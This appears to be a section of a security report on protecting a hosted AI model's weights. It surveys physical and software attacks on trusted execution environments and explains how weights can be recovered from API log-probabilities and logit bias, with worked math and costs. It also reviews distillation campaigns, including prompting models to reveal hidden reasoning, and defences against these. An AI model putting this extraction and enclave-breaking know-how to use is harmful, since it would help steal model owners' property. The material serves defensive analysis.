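The Battering RAM attack misdirects memory accesses. Keysight (2025) explains that the researchers replayed a victim's encrypted data into their own protected area of memory, where the processor decrypted it. On AMD machines, they also replayed the recorded hash of a genuine virtual machine, which made the processor attest that a virtual machine with a back door was genuine. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the attack needs only limited access to the motherboard and leaves no trace.

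WireTap and TEE.fail read the data passing between processor and memory without altering it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building a dictionary of encrypted values and using it to recover the secret signing key from the values the processor fetched while signing a single attestation report. With that key, any computer can pass as a genuine protected Intel machine. The researchers also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which let them pass the check while running GPU workloads without protection.

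A thief with such a key can send the owner's key server a forged report, receive the weights' decryption key and decrypt the file in the platform's own storage, so he doesn't need to read 140 GB through the interposer.

DDRop discards data on its way to memory, so the processor keeps using old values. For *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a board that runs at full memory speed and takes minutes to install. On Intel TDX, they used it to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The board costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

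### The makers' reply in a shared machine room

The chipmakers reply that physical attacks lie outside their threat model. Intel repeats this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD adds in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change how existing processors encrypt memory. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what these enclaves are supposed to protect against.

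AMD published this exclusion years before the attacks, so it didn't change its promise in response to them. The promise depends on the data centre's operator controlling who can touch the servers. In a large commercial data centre, the technicians who open the machines usually have no control over the software.

By contrast, several departments may share a university machine room, and students and contractors come and go. An administrator who controls a server's operating system often has a key to the room as well, so one person can have both the software control and the physical access that the attack requires. The company would still have to trust the university's administrators not to open the case. Confidential computing would help against remote intruders and administrators who never touch the hardware, but it would not meet RAND's condition for SL4 and SL5 that the trusted execution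 environment resist physical attacks.

The company can reduce the risk by putting the servers in a commercial data centre or in a cage that it keeps locked. It can also limit which processors may receive the decryption key for the weights. Chuang and colleagues describe approving only individual processors in known, secure places, so that a forged report from another machine fails.

The company can also check for tampering when a server restarts. In practice, an attacker has to shut the server down to fit a memory board, and the server has to request the key again afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server for especially risky models offline until someone needs it. After an unplanned restart, the company could withhold the key until a person it trusts has looked inside the case. That person should also inspect the server before its first start, since someone could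 have fitted a board earlier.

New hardware doesn't yet solve the problem. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) describes protection for the back of the silicon, but it appears to be for AMD's Versal chips, which aren't server processors. It also doesn't protect the wiring outside the chip, which is where an interposer attacks. NVIDIA's Rubin generation extends encryption across a whole rack, according to VentureBeat. This helps with models too large for eight GPUs, the limit on Blackwell.

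### Attacks by the host's own software

Chipmakers aim to protect against an administrator who never opens the machine's case, but researchers broke this protection on AMD's chips several times in 2026. In January, *StackWarp* (2026) described how a malicious host can take control of a confidential virtual machine by altering its stack pointer, which tells a program where its working data is.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, April 2026) attacked the start-up process. AMD processors contain a small security processor that sets up the table of who may use which memory. By changing how data travels inside the chip, the host can make this setup fail without the security processor detecting it. The host can then read and change the virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100%. *Staleus* (2026) reached the virtual machine's memory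 by giving the security processor and the main cores different views of the same data.

In November, *Mior* (2026) described another way to misroute the security processor's data, this time to a device the attacker controls. The attack requires control of the server's BIOS (its start-up firmware), which a university administrator would probably have. *SKYFALL*, published the same week, recovers fragments of a virtual machine's data from the processor's cache. AMD has prepared fixes for both, but customers have to get them through their server maker. According to The Hacker News, AMD did not plan to send server makers the firmware fix for Mior until December.

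The main software attack on Intel TDX in 2026 exposes users' prompts, not the weights. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) watched which parts of memory the tokeniser accessed as it looked up each word. *OTRO* (2026) reports that they reconstructed prompts from this pattern with over 90% similarity. Confidential mode on the GPU doesn't help, because tokenising happens on the main processor. Intel also excludes this kind of leak from its threat model. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokeniser whose memory accesses look the same for any text, and found the slowdown acceptable.

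On this evidence, Intel is the safer choice for a platform worried about dishonest administrators who attack only through software, though the difference may partly reflect where researchers have looked. NVIDIA's confidential mode is harder to judge because much of it is proprietary. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) found that the mode's many separate data paths make its guarantees hard to reason about.

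### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust a chip. The university running the machine would add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them to get an encrypted answer. But each encrypted value consists of polynomials with thousands of large coefficients, so a simple multiplication becomes a long calculation. Every multiplication also adds noise, which the machine has to reduce with a slow procedure called bootstrapping before the noise makes the answer unusable. Schemes suited to neural networks can only add and multiply, so they have to approximate the exponentials in softmax with polynomials.

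In the basic version, the same key decrypts both the answers and the weights, so the company couldn't give it to users. The company would have to decrypt every answer itself, which would let it read them all.

Secure multi-party computation avoids a single key by splitting each weight into random-looking shares held by several servers, which compute the answer together. The owner has to trust the servers' operators not to combine their shares. The servers must also exchange data throughout the calculation, which slows it down. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on three servers this way and needed about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 200-token paragraph takes nearly 17 hours. A comfortable chat speed of ten tokens a second would be 3,000 times faster, and the example model is ten times as large as the one they ran. Researchers have since published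 faster methods, but these are still far too slow for conversation with a large model.

### Users still receive the answers

Even a perfect enclave would not prevent distillation or training-data extraction, because both need only the model's answers, which the enclave would give to every authorised user. The cryptographic methods have the same limit.

Confidential computing can make distillation harder to notice. If prompts stay encrypted until they reach the virtual machine, the platform can't detect at the gateway that an account is working through a list of questions meant for distillation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement, where the provider decrypts the prompts and forwards them. This still protects the weights, but the provider's staff can read the researchers' questions. The platform could instead put the monitoring inside the attested program and have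 it report only suspicious accounts. Researchers could then read the source code to see what it reports about them.

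## Calculating weights from what the API returns

An attacker with only API access can still learn something about the weights, because the model uses them to calculate every answer. Each number the API returns gives the attacker an equation in which the weights are the unknowns. With enough equations, the attacker can solve for some of the weights.

### Solving for a small model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on services from Amazon and BigML that let customers train small models and query them online. Many such models were logistic regressions, which multiply each input by a weight, add a constant and turn the total into a probability. With two inputs, the formula is:

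p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Anyone who sees p can undo σ by computing ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives back the total inside the brackets. Three queries are then enough to find the three unknowns:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

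So w₁ is 2, w₂ is −1, and the attacker has the whole model.

A model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 on average. They also trained a model on Amazon's live service and copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tried. A small neural network with 2,225 parameters was harder to copy because its equations aren't linear, but 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed on 99.96% of test inputs. When the API returned only the predicted label, copying took up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

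*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats calculating a model's weights from its outputs as a form of code-breaking. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand an attacker who chooses the inputs. Nobody designs neural networks to withstand that attacker, so it would be surprising if they resisted such attacks.

### The last matrix of a large model

Carlini and colleagues got their result on large language models by attacking only the final step, where the scores over the vocabulary equal W · h. Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third score is then always the sum of the first two. Two answers might have the scores (2, 1, 3) and (0, 4, 4). A third answer with the scores (5, 2, 7) equals 2.5 times the first minus 0.125 times the second. Any further answer is also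 a combination of the first two, so someone who sees only the scores can work out that the width is 2.

In general, the attacker collects n score vectors and sets them side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Then

Q = W · H

where the columns of H are the hidden vectors behind those answers. In the example model, W has 128,000 rows and 8,192 columns. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, and a product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors. The rank of Q therefore stops growing at 8,192, however many answers the attacker collects, and this number is the model's width.

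Rounding errors hide the exact point where the rank stops growing, so Carlini and colleagues computed the singular values of Q, which measure how much Q varies in each direction, and looked for a sharp drop. On an open LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters and the same width as the example model, their estimate was within 2 of the true width.

The same calculation yields a matrix of the same shape as W, equal to W · G for some unknown invertible matrix G. The scores can't show what G is, because

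W · h = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h)

For any invertible matrix G, a model with the last matrix W · G and hidden vectors G⁻¹ · h would give exactly the same answers. In the example model, this leaves 67 million of the last matrix's 1.05 billion numbers undetermined.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes how to recover a little more about W. Many models rescale h to a nearly fixed length just before the last matrix, so the hidden vectors lie close to a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid to the log-probabilities recovers the stretching and leaves only a rotation unknown. But an ellipsoid in 8,192 dimensions has about 34 million unknowns, so the attacker would need at least that many full outputs, more than the example platform generates in three days.

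### What the attack cost on OpenAI's models

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's gives the difference between their scores. To see tokens outside the top five, Carlini and colleagues used logit bias, an option that adds a chosen number to a token's score. They pushed four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a reference token, read the log-probabilities, and subtracted the added bias.

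| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the tests, confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using queries that cost under $1,000.

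On the example platform, the difficulty of calculating weights depends almost entirely on what the API returns. With the top five log-probabilities and logit bias, the attacker needs 32,000 requests to get all the scores for one prompt and must repeat this for 8,192 prompts, for a total of 262 million requests. This would take one researcher with 20,000 reply tokens a day about 36 years. If the API returned log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the same researcher would need little more than 8,192 reply tokens, which is less than half of one day's allowance.

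Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of losing this layer, though the width gives a rough idea of a model's total size. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return a log-probability only for the token the model picked, and no longer offer logit bias. Practice seems to vary, since *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes returning log-probabilities for the top 5 or top 20 tokens as typical.

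### When users can see inside the model

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, because the steps before it aren't linear. But most of a model's weights sit in ordinary matrix multiplications of the form y = M · x, with nonlinear steps in between. A user who can read both x and y for one of these doesn't have to deal with the nonlinear steps at all. If the user collects d independent inputs as the columns of X and the matching outputs as the columns of Y, then

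Y = M · X, so M = Y · X⁻¹

Suppose M is a 2-by-2 matrix that turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and the input (1, −1) into (1, −3). Half the sum of the two outputs is (2, 0), which is the first column of M. Half their difference is (1, 3), which is the second column.

Solving for a matrix that takes 8,192 inputs requires 8,192 tokens. The same tokens pass through all 80 layers, so the user can solve for matrices in every layer at once. The widest matrices in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 take 28,672 inputs. On a model of that design, the user could in principle calculate nearly all the weights from about 29,000 tokens, which one researcher receives in a day and a half. In practice, rounding errors would force the user to collect more.

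An egress limit helps here because Y has at least as many entries as M, so the attacker has to download at least as much data as the weights contain. But such a limit is impractical where researchers export activations in bulk.

Several kinds of access together also reveal more than each does alone. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that log-probabilities contain the last activation vector, h, transformed by an unknown matrix G. If the platform also returns h itself, the attacker can solve for W without the unknown G. Gradients reveal W even more directly, because the gradient of a token's score with respect to h is that token's row of W.

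A more careful platform might return only the vectors that pass between layers. The user then sees what goes into a whole layer and what comes out, with nonlinear steps in the middle. Research in 2026 has weakened this protection:

- **One attention head.** Attention is the part of a layer that mixes information from different tokens, and it usually consists of several heads working in parallel. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, recovered the weights of a single head exactly. With only two tokens in the input, softmax reduces to the σ of logistic regression, which the attacker can undo. They also proved that with several heads, different weights can give identical outputs, so exact recovery is impossible in general.
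- **Several heads.** An attacker can manage without the exact weights. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) describes how to build a small transformer that computes the same function as the original.
- **A complete layer.** Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a full layer, including its normalisation steps. The largest had 1.05 million parameters and took 268,088 queries. The copy's outputs were within 0.9% of the original's even when the original ran in BF16, a low-precision format common in language models.

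This is still some way from an attack on a production model. One layer of the example model has about 850 million parameters, some 800 times as many as the largest layer Zheng and colleagues attacked. Their test layers had random rather than trained weights and no information about token positions. They describe another attack, from November 2026, that covers several layers at once, but only on small artificial models whose outputs were computed in 128-bit arithmetic.

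The attacker also chose the input vectors freely, which ordinary API users can't do. In some interpretability experiments, however, researchers insert a vector of their choice into a running model and read the result. A platform's rules for access to internals should therefore treat inserting vectors as riskier than reading them.

### Limiting log-probabilities

For users who see only the API, the platform has several defences. Most of them also take something away from honest researchers.

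| Defence | Effect on recovery of the last matrix | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold log-probabilities but keep logit bias | About 15 times as many queries | Direct measurement of probabilities |
| Return only the top few | With the top five, about 32,000 times as many requests as with full outputs, though the attack still works while users have logit bias | Probabilities of unlikely answers |
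| Round the values | Less precision for the attacker | Very little |
| Add noise | Enough noise stops it | Small differences between prompts or model versions |
| Bar logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request | About 10 times the cost | Studies that steer and measure at once |
| Remove logit bias | Stops every version from 2024 | Restricting answers to valid options, and other steering |

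Withholding log-probabilities means researchers need many more samples to estimate probabilities. To estimate a probability of 1% to within a tenth of its value, they have to sample about 10,000 answers, whereas a single log-probability would give it exactly. But attackers can get around this defence if the API still lets them use logit bias. They raise a token's score until the model picks it, and the amount they had to add is the gap between that token's original score and the top one.

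Returning just one log-probability fails as a defense for a similar reason. An attacker can lower another token's score by 1, which makes the top token slightly more likely, and calculate the other token's probability from the size of that change.

Rounding affects researchers the least. Rounding a log-probability to two decimal places changes the probability by at most 0.5%. But the BF16 results of Zheng and colleagues suggest that an attacker can tolerate a fair amount of rounding. If the platform adds noise, anyone can average it away by sending the same prompt many times. The platform can prevent this by computing the noise from the prompt, so that repeated requests get the same answer. Training a network to resist extraction doesn't look promising, since *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats one such defence.

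Removing logit bias is the best-supported defense, because Ellis and colleagues designed an attack specifically for APIs without it. They fed models strings of unusual characters, which make the next token almost random, and sampled each prompt up to a million times. Eventually the same tokens appeared for most of the prompts, and the researchers estimated the model's width from the rank of the matrix of those tokens' log-probabilities. Their estimates for 32 open models were off by 23% on average. They recovered no weights, and a typical attack used about 400 billion tokens, which an ordinary usage quota would prevent.

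The estimates of depth and total size were based on response times and required only 10 million tokens. They were off by about 53% on average for models above 3 billion parameters, but that is close enough that an owner can't count on keeping a model's rough size secret.

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the model must not produce. This keeps some of logit bias's usefulness, but the list should be short. A user who can see the top five log-probabilities and block thousands of tokens could block the top four, read the next four, and repeat this through the rest of the vocabulary.

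It is less clear how much a short list of log-probabilities hides. Nie and colleagues found that the top 20 covered about 82% of the probability on average for a small model trained on mathematics. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), classifiers trained on a model's top 20 scores did better than chance at guessing details of the input that nobody had asked about. A short list also makes some legitimate uses of full outputs harder. Finlayson and colleagues used full outputs to detect certain kinds of model update and to identify which model had produced an output.

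Based on the rank argument, a research platform could compromise by giving everyone log-probabilities for the same fixed list of 1,000 tokens and no others. The attacker's matrix would then have only 1,000 rows, so its rank couldn't exceed 1,000 and couldn't reveal a width of 8,192. Researchers who score yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions need only a few dozen tokens. The platform would have to refuse requests for other lists, because users could combine the results. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement.

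### Recovering a whole model from text alone

Nobody has recovered the weights of a large language model from its text output. Attackers can extract some networks from their final decisions alone, but the networks tested are small. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes such attacks several orders of magnitude faster on simple fully connected networks and on LeNet-5, an image classifier from the 1990s. The attacker changes an input very slightly until the network's decision flips, then calculates the weights from the points where it flips. A language model's user can't make such small changes because text consists of discrete tokens.

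In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed five obstacles: discrete tokens, unfamiliar activation functions (the nonlinear steps), components such as attention and normalisation, low-precision outputs, and size. Zheng and colleagues have since dealt with all but discrete tokens and size, though only for single small layers. They used language models to help with the mathematics and the code, so progress on those two may come faster than it has so far.

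Text also carries little information compared with the weights. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the example model's weights contain 1.1 trillion bits, so an attacker with no other knowledge of them would need at least 66 billion tokens. The whole platform would take 18 years to generate that many, and 470 days to generate enough for even the 10 GB compressed version. Both times are minimums, because real text conveys far less than 17 bits per token.

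No one has proved that a cleverer attacker couldn't get a close approximation. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learning a model that generates text in nearly the same way. The algorithm relies on a low-rank pattern that language models seem to show, but it needs scores as well as text, and it doesn't recover the original weights. An attacker who only wants a model that works as well has little reason to calculate weights, since training a new model on the API's answers is far easier.

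## Copying a model's abilities by training on its answers

Someone who wants a model as good as the example platform's, but doesn't need the same weights, can train another model on that model's answers, which is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the method as widely used in this year's leading models.

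Permission separates this ordinary practice from adversarial distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, counts distillation as authorised if it happens within one company or under an open model's permissive licence. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank, uses "adversarial" only for unauthorised access to American systems that serves a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction. A British start-up that copied a model through false accounts would fall outside the CNAS definition, though the owner would lose just as much. A hosting platform should therefore treat any distillation without the owner's permission as adversarial.

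### Learning from probabilities or from text

In the original technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, the student sees the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training then reduces

loss = −Σ q(t) · ln p(t)

where q(t) is the teacher's probability for token t, p(t) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose there are three tokens, to which the teacher gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.90. It reaches its minimum of 0.83 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

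A student model trained on text gets only the token the teacher picked, not the probabilities the teacher gave to all the possible tokens. A single example therefore pushes the student's probability for that token towards 1, which is too high if the teacher might have picked another. Over many examples the other tokens appear too, and the average effect is the same as training on the teacher's probabilities. Training on text therefore works, but it takes more examples.

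Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo 3 model, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial APIs don't return enough information for the original distillation technique. The term now nearly always refers to training on text that a model generates. A research platform that returns log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary does provide that information, so it gives a distiller better training data than most commercial APIs do.

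### From prompts to a student

A rival that wants the example model's skill at debugging scientific software would begin by writing prompts that cover many kinds of bug at many levels of difficulty. Writing these prompts is often the hardest part, according to Lambert's later post *How distillation is used today*. OpenThoughts 3, a public training set for reasoning, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, according to the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*.

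The rival then sends the prompts and saves the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, because a student model learns more from answers with reasoning than from answers alone. Many providers hide that reasoning, so distillers try to trick the model into writing it out.

The rival can then filter the answers by running the corrected programs to see which ones work, and by removing duplicates, refusals and answers in which the teacher mentions its own name. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training them to predict Claude's text token by token.

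The student is usually a model that has already learned language, often one anybody can download. Training it on 10 billion tokens takes 1/1,500 of the computation Meta used to train a Llama 3 model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens. The rival then compares student and teacher on fresh problems, writes more prompts where the student is weak, and repeats the process. This takes skill, because answers from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and the best teacher is often a smaller model.

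Developers can also use a stronger model to clean their training data or grade a student model's attempts, according to CNAS. Neither use requires the student to imitate the stronger model's text.

Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because the service already provides the model's answers to users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports no direct attacks on frontier models by the state-backed groups it tracked in 2025, but it does report frequent distillation attempts.

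### Close in mathematics, further behind in science

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its reasoning model R1 into several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on competition math problems (AIME), a broader math test (MATH) and difficult multiple-choice science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
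|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student comes within five points of its teacher on MATH but trails by 22 points on GPQA. Mathematics problems at this level probably depend on a limited number of methods, which worked examples can demonstrate. Science questions also require facts, and a small model can store fewer of them. The two smallest students also started from versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, so training on R1's answers doesn't fully account for their MATH scores.

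A student also learns little about subjects the prompts didn't cover. A distilled model can therefore score as well as its teacher on the tests its maker had in mind but do worse on other tasks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

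### What the companies and agencies reported

The most detailed public report is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. The company found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
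| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Anthropic traced accounts to Moonshot partly by matching request metadata to the public profiles of the company's senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

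Google's disclosure came eleven days before Anthropic's and covers a much smaller campaign of over 100,000 prompts. The attackers told Gemini to write its reasoning in the user's language, and the breadth of their prompts suggested an attempt to copy that reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the hidden reasoning. It did not name a company, and attributed such attempts to researchers and businesses around the world.

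In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either teacher existed, so they could only have helped with later updates. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so learning from its answers would hardly count as an intrusion.

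Evidence also comes from the Chinese side. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. It is fairly safe to conclude that the practice is widespread, but we have only the American companies' and agencies' word for the exact volumes.

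### Proxies, resellers and shared subscriptions

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so developers there need an intermediary. Many use "transfer stations", proxies that resell access to American models and disguise where requests come from. CNAS found that their servers are concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore and often run one of two free programs that pool many API keys behind a single address. Storefronts on Chinese shopping sites sell this access, and the leading Claude reseller has recorded over 50,000 transactions. One operator, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal business expenses.

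Banning accounts does little against a network that replaces each one it loses. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network also mixed distillation requests with requests from ordinary customers, which made the traffic look more normal.

Distillers can also go through legitimate businesses. An aggregator such as OpenRouter gives its customers one connection to many companies' models, and may present its own credentials to the model's host instead of theirs. Cloud providers such as Amazon also sell access to models. Amazon promises customers not to share their prompts and answers with the model's developer, so the developer may never see a campaign that runs through Amazon. If a distiller spreads requests over several of these services, each service sees only part of the campaign.

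The agencies also describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers to save money.

### How much the copied answers contribute

The advisory describes distillation as the critical core of the six companies' work, "not a supplement" to it. The agencies infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. They add that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million excludes the true cost of the data it took.

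CNAS also argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't keep paying for these operations if they got nothing from them. It adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese developers to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", and that China has a less developed industry for expert-written training data, which suggests that its laboratories get such data elsewhere. These reasons support the view that distillation is useful to Chinese companies, but they don't show that the companies depend on it.

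DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry responded by crediting the country's progress to "technological self-reliance". In the state-run *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) object that the agencies provided no evidence (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The advisory's passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot indeed list models and skills without supporting logs or measurements.

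Lambert estimates that the three campaigns Anthropic described yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, with nearly all of them going to MiniMax and Moonshot. Olmo 3 used a set of 20 billion tokens at the stage where a model learns from example answers, so this is enough to improve a model noticeably, though Lambert doubts that it was crucial.

DeepSeek's share, which Lambert calls negligible, comes to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens by his own method. Epoch AI thinks about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. DeepSeek's share could therefore have taught a small model a good deal about reasoning, though it would have mattered less to a company whose models already reasoned well.

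A more basic objection is that the best models now improve through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, so a store of Claude's answers can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mostly give this process a head start. DeepSeek showed that a model can do without that head start by training a version of R1 that had seen no example reasoning first, though the process was less efficient and the model showed some odd behaviour.

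CNAS points out that a teacher model could still help by grading the student's attempts. Lambert replies that the strongest models are too expensive to use this way and that the gain would be small.

Epoch AI takes a position between the two camps. It estimates, with low confidence, that distillation lets a laboratory reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, and much less for a narrow skill. But Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation can close a gap that large.

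CNAS concedes that measuring the effect of distillation directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers had already complained of a lack of evidence in July.

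The people making these estimates have interests too. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China, while Lambert and the Zyphra researcher both build models using other models' answers. Still, the technical argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on who makes it, and the agencies have published nothing that answers it. Distillation looks like a valuable shortcut, especially for a skill the student model lacks, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main source of these companies' progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distil* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback, worst for the independent laboratories. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, think distillation's influence is plausibly significant and deserves attention, partly because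 it may be easier to address than other ways of gaining from American AI.

### Whether it is theft

Google calls distillation without permission a form of intellectual property theft. The developer pays for the research, the data and the failed experiments, and the copier gets much of the benefit for a fraction of the cost. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that the student model may pick up dangerous abilities but lack the training that makes the teacher refuse harmful requests. Other developers can then distil the student, and the original owner has no control over any of the copies.

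The common reply to complaints about this copying is that the copied models also learned from other people's work. AI companies trained their models on enormous amounts of writing from the web, mostly without asking the writers. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called Google's talk of theft "a somewhat loaded position". The Zyphra researcher goes further and argues that Western laboratories distil from people by paying experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. That comparison is weaker, because those experts agreed to the work and were paid for it.

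China's commerce ministry complains of a double standard, since American companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, which used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its own model, Inkling. But Moonshot had released Kimi openly and Thinking Machines could legally learn from it, whereas the terms for Claude and GPT forbid doing the same with their answers.

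Lambert's *The Distillation Panic* (2026) objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because it covers both a standard training method and abuses such as using false identities, breaking terms of service and tricking a model into revealing hidden reasoning. This objection seems right. A company that trained on strangers' writing without permission can't easily call training on its model's answers theft, but it can fairly object to customers who lie about who they are. A court might not agree. The label matters little to a hosting platform, because the platform has promised to protect someone else's model.

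### What a research platform would meet

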